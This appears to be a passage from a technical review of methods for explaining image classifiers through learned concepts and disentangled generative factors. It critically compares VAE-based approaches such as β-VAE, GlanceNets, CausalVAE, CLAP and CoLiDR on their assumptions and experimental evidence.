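O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explained a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats using two causal factors (α), four other factors (β) and λ = 0.05. They found that the information flow to the classifier's output was large from each causal factor and small from the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training maximises C, the information flow from α, and so limits the flow from β. During training, C reached 1.03 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Since α and β are independent, that leaves at most 0.07 nats for β. The high value of C does guarantee that somebody who knew α could predict the classifier's output on generated images at least 95 per cent of the time.

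The factor-removal test is more informative because it starts from real images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues encoded each validation image, replaced one latent value with a random draw from the prior, decoded the result and classified it. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced a causal factor and barely changed when they replaced any other factor. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), one reviewer found it odd that the causal factor with the higher information flow had the smaller effect on accuracy.

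Verhoeven and colleagues rewrote the code and reproduced the image results, including the removal test, which they extended to the digits. The separation of α from β therefore seems reliable on these datasets. Neither team tested whether people could agree on names for the factors.

### Switches in place of sliders

Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, show that one factor can mix several nameable properties. They trained O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model to explain a classifier of the letters A to F, using ten continuous factors, three of them causal. The most influential factor changed the bottom, middle and right strokes together. Lowering it turned one D into a B and another D into a C. The designers of a rival method chose this single example, but the model's objective does permit such mixing.

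Tran and colleagues instead look for parts that are either present or absent, so an explanation can take the form "this is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke and no right stroke". Each concept has a switch s, equal to 0 or 1, and a continuous variable v for variation within the concept, such as the length of the stroke. The decoder receives s and v only as their product, s × v, along with some general variables for properties such as slant. If v could be close to zero, a concept would look much the same on or off, so they draw v from a distribution that stays above 0.5. Training then maximises the information flow from the switches to the classifier's output.

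Tran and colleagues also drop the assumption that the causal factors are independent of each other. An E has both a middle and a bottom stroke, so those two switches tend to be on together. They estimate how often each combination of switches occurs in the data and use these frequencies to calculate the information flow. The switches as a group are still independent of the other variables, so the flow from the group still equals its mutual information with Y. Flow and mutual information can differ for a single switch, so they measure its effect by flipping it and counting how often the predicted class changes.

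Influence alone still produced poor explanations. On the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, one switch simply replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1, which changes the output but doesn't show what distinguishes the digits. Tran and colleagues therefore let users add penalties for unwanted changes. They used one penalty to limit the number and size of pixel changes when a switch flips, and another to make turning a switch on only add ink and turning it off only remove ink. With both penalties, the model learned the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. On the letters, it learned a bottom, a right and a middle stroke. Removing the bottom stroke of an E gives an F, removing its middle stroke gives a C, and adding a right stroke gives a B.

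The concepts can be named in large part because of these penalties, which suit dark-and-light drawings made of strokes. A user would need different penalties for colour photographs or text. Separate training runs also found different sets of concepts. The penalties made the concepts more similar across runs, but Tran and colleagues measured this only on the best four of ten runs. They warn that users could keep retraining until they got concepts they liked.

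### What the causal claim covers

The NeurIPS meta-review criticized O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper for overstating its causal framing. In a graph where α has no causes, intervening on α is equivalent to observing it, so the causal theory adds nothing to the calculation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concede that mutual information is generally a correlational measure and that its causal reading here depends on their modelling choices.

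The claim holds for the combined system of decoder and classifier. A program draws α and β independently, and changing α and running the system again changes the output. But α may not match a cause in the process that produced the photographs. In the data where most cats are brown, being a cat and being brown are correlated, so two independent latent variables cannot equal those two properties. A decoder might instead learn one variable that makes an animal both more cat-like and browner. This variable would have a large information flow to the output of a classifier that responds only to brown. The traversal would show a brown cat turning into another animal of a different colour, and the user could easily conclude that the classifier recognises cats.

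In the earlier *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) intervened inside the network. They trained autoencoders on the activations at three or four layers of an image classifier, rewarding codes that were sparse and smooth and that preserved the classifier's output. They then switched off each channel of the code at random with probability 0.1, recorded the downstream effects, and fitted a causal model to the results. In a pedestrian detector, a channel that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097 on the output, compared with 0.0007 for one that seemed to respond to feet. These interventions act on the network's own computation, so the causal claim is more direct, but the method requires access to the activations. The researchers chose the names "outline" and "feet" by looking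 at images with similar codes, and didn't test them.

### How many factors

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' experiments have one or two causal factors and at most eight latent variables. Tran and colleagues found three binary concepts for the letters and used two for each of their other datasets. Neither method has a fixed upper limit, but the amount of computation rises quickly. The selection procedure trains new models each time it changes K, L or λ. Verhoeven and colleagues needed 34 minutes to train one explainer for the 3s and 8s, compared with 5 minutes for a plain VAE and about 1 minute for the classifier. Tran and colleagues' calculation goes through every on/off combination of the concepts, which means 8 combinations for three concepts but over a billion for thirty. Sampling the combinations would avoid that, but the estimate would be noisier.

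Verhoeven and colleagues also tried to explain a film review classifier. They trained a text VAE with 32 latent variables, which took more than five hours, but could not get it to separate causal from non-causal factors. They doubt that the method works beyond small datasets and simple classifiers. One failure does not settle whether they are right, because text VAEs are hard to train, but the work discussed here includes no success on a larger problem.

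Some later methods avoid the difficulty by changing the task. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) also learns binary concepts without labels, but builds them into a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. CLAP likewise learns factors and a predictor together. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the existing classifier and allows concepts to influence each other, but the user has to supply both the concepts and a causal model of them. *OCCAM* (2026) proposes concepts for each image, removes them one at a time and measures how the prediction changes. Its concepts have names from the start, but it can test only those it proposes.

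## Recovering the factors that generate the data

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues build a generative model around one classifier. An older approach models the data without reference to a classifier, tries to give each generative factor its own coordinate, and treats those coordinates as concepts that any later classifier can use. However, a factor recovered this way may play no part in the network being explained.

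### What the extra weight does

The best-known model of this kind is the β-VAE, from Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*. It keeps the VAE's two terms and multiplies the second by a number β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β penalizes information in the code more heavily, so the code carries less of it.

A linear decoder shows which information is lost first as β increases. Suppose that a factor causes pixel variation with variance v, and that the decoder allows for noise with variance s². Storing R nats about the factor reduces the squared error from v to v·e^(−2R). This improves the reconstruction term by (v/2s²)(1 − e^(−2R)) but adds a penalty of βR. The first small amount of information improves reconstruction by v/s² per nat, so the factor enters the code only if v/s² exceeds β. The best amount to store is then ½ ln(v/βs²). Let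 v/s² be 100 for position and 3 for rotation. At β = 1, the code holds 2.3 nats about position and 0.55 about rotation. At β = 4, it holds 1.6 nats about position and none about rotation, whose coordinate then reproduces the prior. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) counts the coordinates in use by this measure, calling one informative if its average divergence from the prior exceeds a threshold.

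Burgess, Higgins and colleagues found the same ordering on dSprites in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018). They gave a simplified model the true factors and slowly raised the total information it could pass to the decoder. Below 5 nats, it passed on only horizontal and vertical position. It began to pass on scale at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8.

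Burgess and colleagues suggest that each factor gets its own coordinate because of the encoder's noise. The encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, and it does best to store position precisely and size coarsely. It can't do that on axes rotated by 45 degrees, because the noise from both coordinates spreads equally over position and size. This argument depends on the factors having unequal effects on the pixels. In the dSprites experiment, horizontal and vertical position received equal shares of the information, so the argument doesn't explain why the coordinates would align with those two axes rather than the diagonals.

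A high β also blurs the reconstructions. Burgess and colleagues therefore propose replacing the second term with −γ|KL − C|, where γ is a fixed weight and the target C rises during training. The model then adds factors one by one and ends with sharp images. The impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement still holds. These methods impose a bias that often helps, but someone must select the good models.

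### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Two consecutive frames from a camera watching a robot arm usually differ in one or two joint angles, while the lighting and background stay the same. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) introduced a training method that uses pairs of images related in this way. In their model, the first image is generated from factors z, and the second from the same factors except for k of them, for which new values are drawn. The method doesn't require labels for which factors changed.

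With unlimited pairs and a known k, every model that fits the pairs provably has one coordinate per true factor, up to reordering and a one-to-one change of units. This requires the factors to be independent and continuous, and the generator to be smooth and invertible. For every factor, there must also be some chance that two randomly chosen pairs both keep that factor fixed and have no other fixed factor in common. With five factors, this last condition requires at least two changes per pair, since two sets of four unchanged factors always overlap in three or more. In the experiments, though, the method did better when fewer factors changed, so the theorem is only a rough guide to when the method works.

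The algorithm encodes both images and measures the KL divergence between the two encodings for each coordinate. It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, and coordinates above it count as changed. If the divergences for five coordinates are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.55 and only the third coordinate counts as changed. Before decoding, the algorithm averages the two encodings of each unchanged coordinate, so the decoded images can differ only through the third.

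Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and images of a real robot arm. These models were clearly more disentangled than 9,000 unsupervised ones. They were competitive even when the researchers selected the best unsupervised models using the true factors and selected the pair-trained models using only reconstruction loss on pairs. This makes it much easier to find the good runs without labels. In most cases β = 1 worked best, so the extra weight seems to matter little once pairs are available.

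However, the pairs came from datasets with known factors, where a program can control exactly how many factors change. Older methods that require the user to state what changed did worse when a pair differed in more ways than stated. The new method avoids this error, but it still assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

### Bottlenecks, extraction and VAEs compared

If concept labels exist, one more direct option is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Kazhdan and colleagues explain that one can train its concept predictor and final classifier separately, train the classifier on the predictor's outputs, or train both together on the task error plus λ times the concept error. When the concepts don't contain everything the task needs, joint training can raise accuracy by letting other information into the concept values, but then a high value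 for "heart" may also carry information about size.

Concept extraction (CME) starts from a network already trained for a task. It uses a few labelled examples to fit a probe for each concept, then predicts the task answer from the concepts.

Kazhdan and colleagues compared these two methods with a VAE trained on pairs. They used subsets of dSprites (36,864 images) and Shapes3D (14,000), and added a classifier to the VAE to predict concept values from its latent code. On dSprites, both the bottleneck models and the VAEs needed almost 40 per cent of the labels, covering as many as 14,700 images, to pass 60 per cent accuracy. Guessing would score about 15 per cent on the five factors that vary, so 60 per cent is well above chance, but it is low given so many labels and such simple images. The bottleneck models did somewhat better than the VAEs with the same number of labels, probably because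 they are trained directly for concept accuracy.

Extraction needed only 500 labelled images, but its success depended on the task. Kazhdan and colleagues trained networks on three tasks for each dataset. For dSprites, the tasks were to name the object's shape, to decide whether it was a heart, and to decide whether it was either a heart or large, but not both. Extraction solved all three tasks well, but its concept accuracy fell steadily from the first to the third, as the answer contained less information about the exact shape and size. For example, a network that only has to recognise hearts does not need to distinguish squares from ellipses.

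This counts as a failure if the goal is a general-purpose concept detector, but not if the goal is to learn what the network represents, because it shows that the distinction is hard to find in the network's activations.

To measure how strongly the VAE favours factors that have a large effect on the pixels, Kazhdan and colleagues made two versions of dSprites with the same factors and the same number of values for each. In one, the four allowed positions were ten steps apart, and in the other they were adjacent. Spreading the positions out made the VAE much worse at recovering the other three factors but had little effect on the bottleneck model. When they added colour to dSprites, how well the VAE recovered it depended heavily on whether the alternative to green was purple, blue or a nearby turquoise. The linear example predicts this bias. It is worrying because a property can matter a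 great deal to people and still change very few pixels.

### Matching coordinates to labels

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) combine a VAE with a concept bottleneck. They first adopt a stricter definition of success, in which a coordinate is aligned with a factor if the factor alone determines it and it only rises, or only falls, as the factor increases. A coordinate equal to the heart's distance from the centre line would meet the first condition, since it depends only on horizontal position, but would fail the second, because it is the same for positions equally far to the left and right.

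A GlanceNet divides its latent variables into labelled concepts and unlabelled variables. The decoder uses both groups, but the linear classifier uses only the labelled concepts, so the model can reconstruct unlabelled details without using them to classify. The prior has a separate normal distribution for each class. The training objective combines reconstruction and classification terms with a penalty of β times the divergence from the class's prior and another penalty when a concept coordinate disagrees with its label.

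Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, images of a robot arm, and ten attributes of celebrity photographs, with between 1 and 100 per cent of the training images labelled. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally accurate in 14. The photographs were a weaker test than they might appear, because the ten attributes were the ones, out of 40 in the dataset, that bottleneck models could fit well.

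On dSprites, both methods reached very high alignment with only 1 per cent of the labels, compared with the 40 per cent above. Part of the gap comes from dataset size, since 1 per cent of the full training set is about 5,900 images, not so far below 14,700. The scores also measure different things. Alignment is high if each coordinate broadly follows one factor, whereas Kazhdan and colleagues required the exact value, such as one position out of 16.

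Leakage is the other target. In a test that Marconato and colleagues took from earlier work, a model learns the concepts "4" and "5" from images of those two digits only. A classifier then uses the two concept values to decide whether other digits are odd or even. These values should not help, but the bottleneck model's values gave about 64 per cent accuracy. In a harsher test on dSprites, position hardly varied during training, yet the bottleneck model's concepts revealed it about 90 per cent of the time.

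GlanceNets limit this leakage by rejecting unfamiliar inputs. An image is rejected if its code lies too far from the centre of every class or if the decoder reconstructs it badly, with thresholds set to admit 95 per cent of the training images. GlanceNets rejected about 85 per cent of the unseen digits, and accuracy on the odd-or-even question fell to about 51 per cent. But Marconato and colleagues gave rejected images a random answer, which guarantees a score near chance. Without the rejection step, leakage returned to the bottleneck model's level on the digits and was worse on dSprites. The extra information is therefore still in the coordinates. The filter blocks its use on unfamiliar inputs but doesn't reduce leakage on images that resemble the training data.

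### Factors that cause each other

Assuming that the factors are independent is convenient but often false. For example, when a lamp shines on a pendulum, the angles of the lamp and the pendulum together determine the shadow's position and length.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, put a causal graph inside the VAE. The encoder produces independent noise terms ε, and a causal layer turns them into concepts z:

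z = Aᵀz + ε, so z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The entry A_ji is the strength of the arrow from concept j to concept i. If smiling has an arrow of strength 0.8 to an open mouth, then z_mouth = 0.8 z_smile + ε_mouth. Raising z_smile by 1 raises z_mouth by 0.8, but setting z_mouth by hand does not change z_smile. A second layer, where the user intervenes, recomputes each concept from its direct causes using a mildly nonlinear function. Training also pushes tr[(I + (c/m)A∘A)ⁿ] − n to zero, where n is the number of concepts and c/m is a positive constant. This expression adds up the routes through the graph that lead back to their starting point, so it is zero only if there are no loops.

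The method learns the graph, but it needs a label for every concept. The labels set the prior for each coordinate and help determine which arrows the method learns, because A must predict each label from its causes. Yang and colleagues prove an identifiability result for the case with labels, and their experiments suggest how much the method depends on them. The scores below measure how much information the learned coordinates share with the concept labels, as a percentage.

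| Dataset (four concepts each) | CausalVAE | Labels, no graph | No labels, no graph layer | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Flowing water | 72.1 | 75.5 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| Faces: smile | 83.7 | 78.8 | 27.2 | 22.5 |
| Faces: beard | 92.3 | 89.8 | 11.4 | 22.4 |

A labelled VAE without a graph does almost as well as one with a graph, and slightly better on the flowing water. The graph makes the model respond sensibly to interventions. Turning the pendulum moves the shadow to the right place, while moving the shadow doesn't affect the pendulum. Yang and colleagues report that the learned graph for faces converged to the true one. The face dataset records only attributes, so the "true" graph is presumably the researchers' own judgement.

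Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, require different data instead of trying to learn the graph. They call factors causally disentangled if one can control them separately. Their method needs one set of ordinary training images and, for each concept, another set in which somebody has intervened on that concept. In one of their datasets of rendered objects, the ordinary images have object and background colours between orange and green. One extra set has background colours between blue and red, and another has object colours in that range.

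Markham and colleagues insert a small module in front of the decoder of an existing model. It computes the concepts as c = A₀ε, where ε is a vector of noise terms and the matrix A₀ gives the overall effect of each term on each concept, without separating direct causes from indirect ones. For images from an intervention on concept j, the module removes the other influences on that concept, learns new weights for its effects, and reuses the rest of A₀. After training, a user can apply two interventions at once to generate a combination absent from the training data, such as a blue object on a red background. Markham and colleagues prove that interventions on each individual concept are enough to identify the concepts' representations and joint distribution, provided that the concepts are noisy linear functions of the model's internal code and that different codes always give different images.

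The paper's measure of success was the distance between generated images and held-out real ones, where lower is better. On the paper's own simulated scenes, which had four causally dependent concepts, combining two interventions scored 0.127, against 0.212 for the same base model trained on all the images mixed together. On the rendered objects, the scores were 0.051 for the combined interventions and 0.056 for the base model. Adding the module to a model after its initial training scored 0.063, worse than the base model. The VAE trained on pairs did far worse in every test, but it also reconstructed images badly, and the distance between images can't distinguish poor control from poor image quality. None of these scores measures whether each coordinate recovered its factor.

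CausalVAE therefore needs someone to label every concept, and the newer method needs someone to change each one. *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) instead keeps the factors independent and builds the concepts for a task from them.

### More than six factors

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides a much harder test than dSprites or Shapes3D. It uses 24 simulated scenes, including people in rooms, colliding objects, robots and traffic. Each scene has between 3 and 129 latent variables, all known exactly. A method is scored by pairing each true variable with a different learned coordinate and averaging the strength of their correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

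On three image scenes, an encoder trained on the true factor values scored 0.99, so the images contain the information and the network can extract it. The best of four methods trained without those values averaged 0.58, and the others scored between 0.26 and 0.43. On two video scenes, no method exceeded 0.26.

These methods were tested on data that didn't meet their assumptions. The best one requires the factors to vary across 2n + 1 sets of conditions for n changing factors, but the data had only four. When Chen and colleagues rendered a new version of one scene with enough sets, the method's score rose clearly. In another experiment, wrong labels for the conditions did more damage than having too few conditions. A simulator can produce more conditions, but an existing collection of photographs is limited to the variation it already contains.

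In 2026, Li and colleagues kept the causal assumptions fixed but replaced pixel reconstruction with a task in which the model had to pick out the matching view of the same image, or the correct next moment of a video, from a set of alternatives. The score rose from 0.48 to 0.62 on an image scene with 7 variables and from 0.25 to 0.36 on a robot video with 57. One plausible reason is that the new task doesn't favour the variables that change the most pixels. The robot score is still low, although a regression on the whole code explained 92 per cent of the variance in the robot's variables. The code contained most of the information about them, but mixed it across its coordinates.

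## Learning factors and task-specific concepts together

Which factors matter depends on the task. Suppose one classifier has to find hearts on the left of a dSprites image and another has to find hearts in the top half. The same six factors generate the images for both, but vertical position is irrelevant to the first classifier and horizontal position to the second.

Two models learn the factors and a classifier together, but they differ in what the task determines. In CLAP ("concept learning and prediction"), from *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022), the task determines which of the factors are the concepts. For the first classifier, these would be shape and horizontal position. The model from *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* keeps the factors the same for every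 task and combines them into concepts, so "heart on the left" can be a single concept.

### Factors that depend on the label

Taeb and colleagues have in mind a hospital with X-ray images X and disease labels Y, but no labels for anything else visible in the images. They assume that the disease comes first. It affects the core factors Z_c, such as the shape of the lungs. These combine with style factors Z_s, such as the type of scanner, to produce the image:

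Y → Z_c → X ← Z_s.

Given the label, the core factors are independent and normally distributed, with means and variances that can depend on the label. The style factors have the same distribution for every label. An unknown one-to-one function maps the core and style factors together to an image.

A concept in CLAP is therefore a factor whose distribution changes with the label, and there may be no name for it. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a survey, treats identifiability and meaning as separate requirements, since a method can recover well-defined factors that nobody can interpret. The survey lists CLAP among the methods that use extra information, here the label, to help them learn meaningful factors. A doctor still has to look at latent traversals and decide what each factor represents.

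### Two encoders and one decoder

Taeb and colleagues show that a simple model, a VAE trained on the images with an added classifier that uses some of its coordinates, can predict as well as possible without finding the concepts. Any invertible linear mixture of the core factors contains the same information as the factors, and a linear classifier can adjust its weights to suit the mixture.

CLAP therefore trains a second VAE alongside the first. Its encoder receives the label as well as the image, and for each value of the label, its prior is a separate normal distribution with independent core coordinates. This can rule out the mixtures, as explained below. But the second VAE cannot classify a new image, because it needs the label as an input.

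The two VAEs share a decoder, so the encoder that sees only the image must learn the same axes as the one that also sees the label. For example, if the decoder draws wide lungs when the first coordinate is 2, both encoders must set that coordinate to about 2 to reconstruct an image of wide lungs. After training, a user needs only the image-only encoder, its linear classifier, and the decoder for drawing traversals.

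The full objective, which training maximises, is

L_p + L_cl − λρ.

L_p rewards reconstruction and prediction by the first VAE, L_cl rewards reconstruction by the second, and both include the usual divergence from a prior. The last term is a sparsity penalty ρ with weight λ. In the theory, ρ is the number of coordinates that affect the decoder or the classifier. A count is hard to optimise, so in the experiments Taeb and colleagues penalise the length of each core coordinate's weight vector, which concatenates its decoder and classifier weights.

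The penalty encourages the model to predict from the same coordinates it uses to draw. If a coordinate's decoder weights have length 3 and it gains classifier weights of length 4, its penalty rises from 3 to √(3² + 4²) = 5, an increase of 2. Giving the same classifier weights to an unused coordinate would add 4. When Taeb and colleagues removed the penalty, the model used some coordinates for prediction and different ones for drawing, so the traversals no longer explained the predictions.

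### How varied the labels must be

Taeb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited noise-free data and perfect training, CLAP recovers the true core factors up to reordering and rescaling, and its classifier is as accurate as any classifier could be. The user doesn't have to know the number of factors, as long as the model has at least as many core and style coordinates as there are true core and style factors, respectively.

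The theorem requires that the generator and decoder be continuous and one-to-one, and that a simple classifier be able to make the best possible prediction from the true core factors. The labels must also affect the core factors differently enough that, for some pair of label values, the ratio of a factor's variance under one value to its variance under the other is different for every core factor and never equal to 1.

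Suppose that position and size both have variance 1 under one label. If their variances are unequal under the other label, the axes rotated by 45 degrees are dependent under that label, as in the earlier example, which rules them out. If both variances rise to 4 instead, the rotated axes fit as well as position and size under both labels. A change in the means alone would not rule out the rotated axes either, because rotating two independent normal variables with equal variances leaves them independent whatever their means.

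Two label values can therefore be enough for any number of core factors. According to Taeb and colleagues, the earlier theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues needs at least 2k label values for k normally distributed factors. Taeb and colleagues add that the factors don't all have to change at once, as long as each changes between some pair of labels. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) addresses when such guarantees extend to attributes absent from training, a question CLAP's theorem leaves open.

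The assumption that the core factors are independent within each label is harder to satisfy. For "heart on the left", the factors determine the label. Every heart labelled 0 is on the right, while squares and ellipses labelled 0 can be on either side. Shape and position are therefore dependent among images labelled 0, although they are independent in the whole dataset. The assumption is more plausible for X-rays, where the disease comes before the factors, but a patient's age or build could still affect both the heart and the lungs.

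### Rendered objects and chest X-rays

Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on Shapes3D, MPI3D and SmallNORB, three collections of object images with known factors. In each, they chose two or three factors as the concepts to discover and used them to define three or four yes-or-no labels. In MPI3D, for example, the concepts were colour, shape and size, and one label was "yes" for cones and pyramids. The model had 10 core and 20 style coordinates, many more than it needed.

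Accuracy was above 0.99 on all three datasets. In the traversals, each coordinate that mattered for prediction seemed to change one of the chosen factors, and the classifier gave the remaining coordinates negligible weight. A version without the second VAE also predicted well, but traversing a single coordinate changed several factors at once, as expected from the theory.

The evidence that CLAP recovered the factors is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. Taeb and colleagues judged recovery by looking at traversals and gave no numerical score, although they had the true factor values. They also chose the training settings by inspecting traversals of the training images. They argue that an expert would do the same in practice, but an expert wouldn't already know the true factors. Someone who knows that they are colour, shape and size can keep adjusting the settings until those three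 appear.

The labels also break one of the theorem's assumptions. In MPI3D, the images whose only "yes" is for the third label are all cones. The small ones are red or blue, and the large ones are white, brown or olive, so size and colour are strongly dependent within this group. CLAP seems to have separated them anyway, which is encouraging for practical use, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

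CLAP recovered the concepts less well when Taeb and colleagues kept only one of the four MPI3D labels, which was "yes" for small objects with one of four colours and one of four shapes. They conclude that a single label was not informative enough, although the two values of a yes-or-no label can be enough for the theorem. Dependence between the factors probably contributed too, because the "no" images include everything that fails at least one of the three conditions. In Shapes3D, the four labels together divide the images into seven groups, and size and colour vary independently within each. Several overlapping labels can therefore help both by changing the factors' variances and by making the factors independent within each group.

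For a realistic test, Taeb and colleagues used chest X-rays with 14 disease labels. CLAP's accuracy was 0.903, compared with 0.898 for CCVAE, an earlier VAE-based classifier. Neither figure shows that the model can diagnose disease. According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, only 10.3 per cent of the images in this collection are labelled with atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) and 2.5 per cent with an enlarged heart. A model that always answered "absent" would therefore be right about 90 and 97 per cent of the time on these two labels. *Efficient Thorax Disease Classification and Localization Using DCNN and Chest X-ray Images* gives counts showing that disease is more common in the official test set, where 61 per cent of images have at least one label, compared with 42 per cent in the training set. Still,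 if 0.903 is an average over the 14 labels, a model that never reported a disease might score about as well.

The traversals are more informative. One of CLAP's coordinates mainly changed the shape of the heart and another the shape of the lungs, while CCVAE's coordinates changed both together. The classifier also gave lung shape more weight for infiltration, in which dense substances collect in the lungs, than for atelectasis. These results are consistent with CLAP learning separate, relevant concepts, but Taeb and colleagues report no test in which several doctors independently named the coordinates.

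### CoLiDR's mixtures of factors

CLAP and GlanceNets both match each concept to a single factor. In *CoLiDR*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object that the concepts people use often combine several factors, and that several concepts can share a factor. "Black hair" shares hair with "blonde hair" and the color black with "black beard". If each concept were a separate generative factor, the model could not represent what they share.

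CoLiDR first learns factors with a β-VAE, without factor labels. A small network then transforms each factor separately, and a linear layer forms each concept as a weighted sum of the results. Concept labels supervise this step. Another set of networks maps the concepts back to the factors, and training penalises the difference between the recovered and original factors. Finally, a linear classifier predicts the task label from the concepts.

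CoLiDR adds the transformed factors, so it can represent "heart on the left" as a high total score. However, it can't represent "either a heart or large, but not both", one of the tasks Kazhdan and colleagues used. Being a heart would have to raise the score for small objects and lower it for large ones, which is impossible if each factor contributes independently.

Sinha and colleagues tested the model on dSprites, Shapes3D, celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and animal photographs with 85. They left out some subjective attributes from the two photo collections. The model performed about as well as GlanceNets and concept bottleneck models on the first three datasets. On the animal photographs, it got 36 per cent of the concept labels wrong, compared with 44 per cent for GlanceNets and 33 per cent for the bottleneck model.

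CoLiDR's heatmaps were also clearly better than the bottleneck model's at covering the part of a face that matches a concept. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, CoLiDR scored 0.63 using its two most important factors per concept, and the bottleneck model scored 0.24. These scores don't show that the factors are the right ones, because different factors can occupy the same pixels, as hair colour and hair texture do, or a digit's loops and stroke thickness.

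Sinha and colleagues excluded CLAP from their comparison, arguing that its factors are not identifiable without labelled concepts. This reason is unconvincing because the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns models trained only on images, and CLAP also uses task labels. CLAP's assumptions may fail on real data, but including it would have helped to show how much that matters.

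### A heart on the left, in numbers

The same three researchers then replaced CoLiDR's concept labels with labels for the generative factors. In this later model, the task determines how the factors combine into concepts. Its equation is

c = h(Aᵀz) + ε,

where z holds the factors, c holds the concepts, h is a function that may be nonlinear, and ε is random noise. Each column of the matrix A gives the weights of the arrows from the factors to one concept. The graph has no arrows between factors or between concepts. The classifier then computes

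y = σ(w₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and wᵢ is the weight of concept i.

For "heart on the left", let z₁ be 1 for a heart and 0 for other shapes, and let z₂ be 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Suppose the first column of A is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Without the noise, the first entry of Aᵀz is z₁ + z₂, which equals 2 for a heart on the left, 1 for an image that meets only one condition, and 0 for one that meets neither. If h subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, the concept c₁ equals 1 for a heart on the left and 0 for everything else. With w₀ = −5, w₁ = 10 and all other weights zero, the classifier assigns a probability of σ(5), or 99.3 per cent, to hearts on the left and 0.7 per cent to all other images.

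In this solution, c₁ is the concept "heart on the left". Another solution makes the same decisions with two separate concepts, c₁ = z₁ and c₂ = z₂, and weights w₁ = w₂ = 10 and w₀ = −15. A heart on the left again gets σ(5), an image that meets only one condition gets σ(−5), and one that meets neither gets σ(−15). We therefore can't tell from the task labels whether the concept is the combination or its two parts. Sinha and colleagues describe h as nonlinear but say they implemented the step from factors to concepts as a linear layer. If h is linear, then apart from the noise, the prediction depends only on the combined effect of A and the weights w, and infinitely many matrices can produce the same effect.

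Other parts of the training must determine which of these solutions the model learns. One term in the loss uses the inverse of A to turn the concepts back into factors and penalises any mismatch with the factor labels. This helps the concepts retain information about all the factors, but it doesn't favour the combined concept over the separate ones. In the published example for this task, the most heavily weighted concept did combine shape and horizontal position.

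### How well the matrix found the relevant factors

The experiments used 9 yes-or-no tasks on dSprites and 12 on Shapes3D (the appendix lists 13). Each task, such as finding hearts or large hearts at the top of the image, depended on two or three factors. To score a matrix, Sinha and colleagues took the concept with the highest weight in the classifier and checked whether the largest entries in its column belonged to the relevant factors. The table shows the average share of relevant factors found this way.

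| Treatment of A | dSprites, two factors | dSprites, three factors | Shapes3D, two factors | Shapes3D, three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Rescaling and clipping | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Same, with penalty on A | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Relevant factors set by hand | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Relevant factors are easier to guess when there are more of them. Choosing two of six factors at random would find a third of the relevant ones on average, and choosing three would find half. By that standard, 0.93 and 0.88 on dSprites are good results. The Shapes3D score of 0.69 for three factors is only moderately above chance, and the unconstrained score of 0.41 is below chance.

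The scoring method also assumes that one concept contains the whole answer. A model that predicted perfectly from separate concepts for shape and position would appear to have missed a factor. Some of the errors may therefore be acceptable alternative solutions.

The penalty on A improved every score, but the paper's explanation for it is wrong. The penalty is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Sinha and colleagues say that it prevents the matrix from assigning zero weights, but they multiply it by 0.5 and add it to a loss that training minimises. The norm is smallest when every entry is zero, so this term pushes the weights towards zero.

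The other constraint on A divides the matrix by its largest value, which prevents all the entries from vanishing but doesn't make the penalty work as described. If the largest entry is 1, a six-by-six matrix with no other non-zero entries has a norm of 1, while a matrix filled with ones has a norm of 6. The penalty alone would therefore favour a single dominant arrow, which the researchers wanted to avoid. It does discourage large weights more than small ones, so it can spread a fixed total weight over several entries, but keeping an arrow never lowers the penalty.

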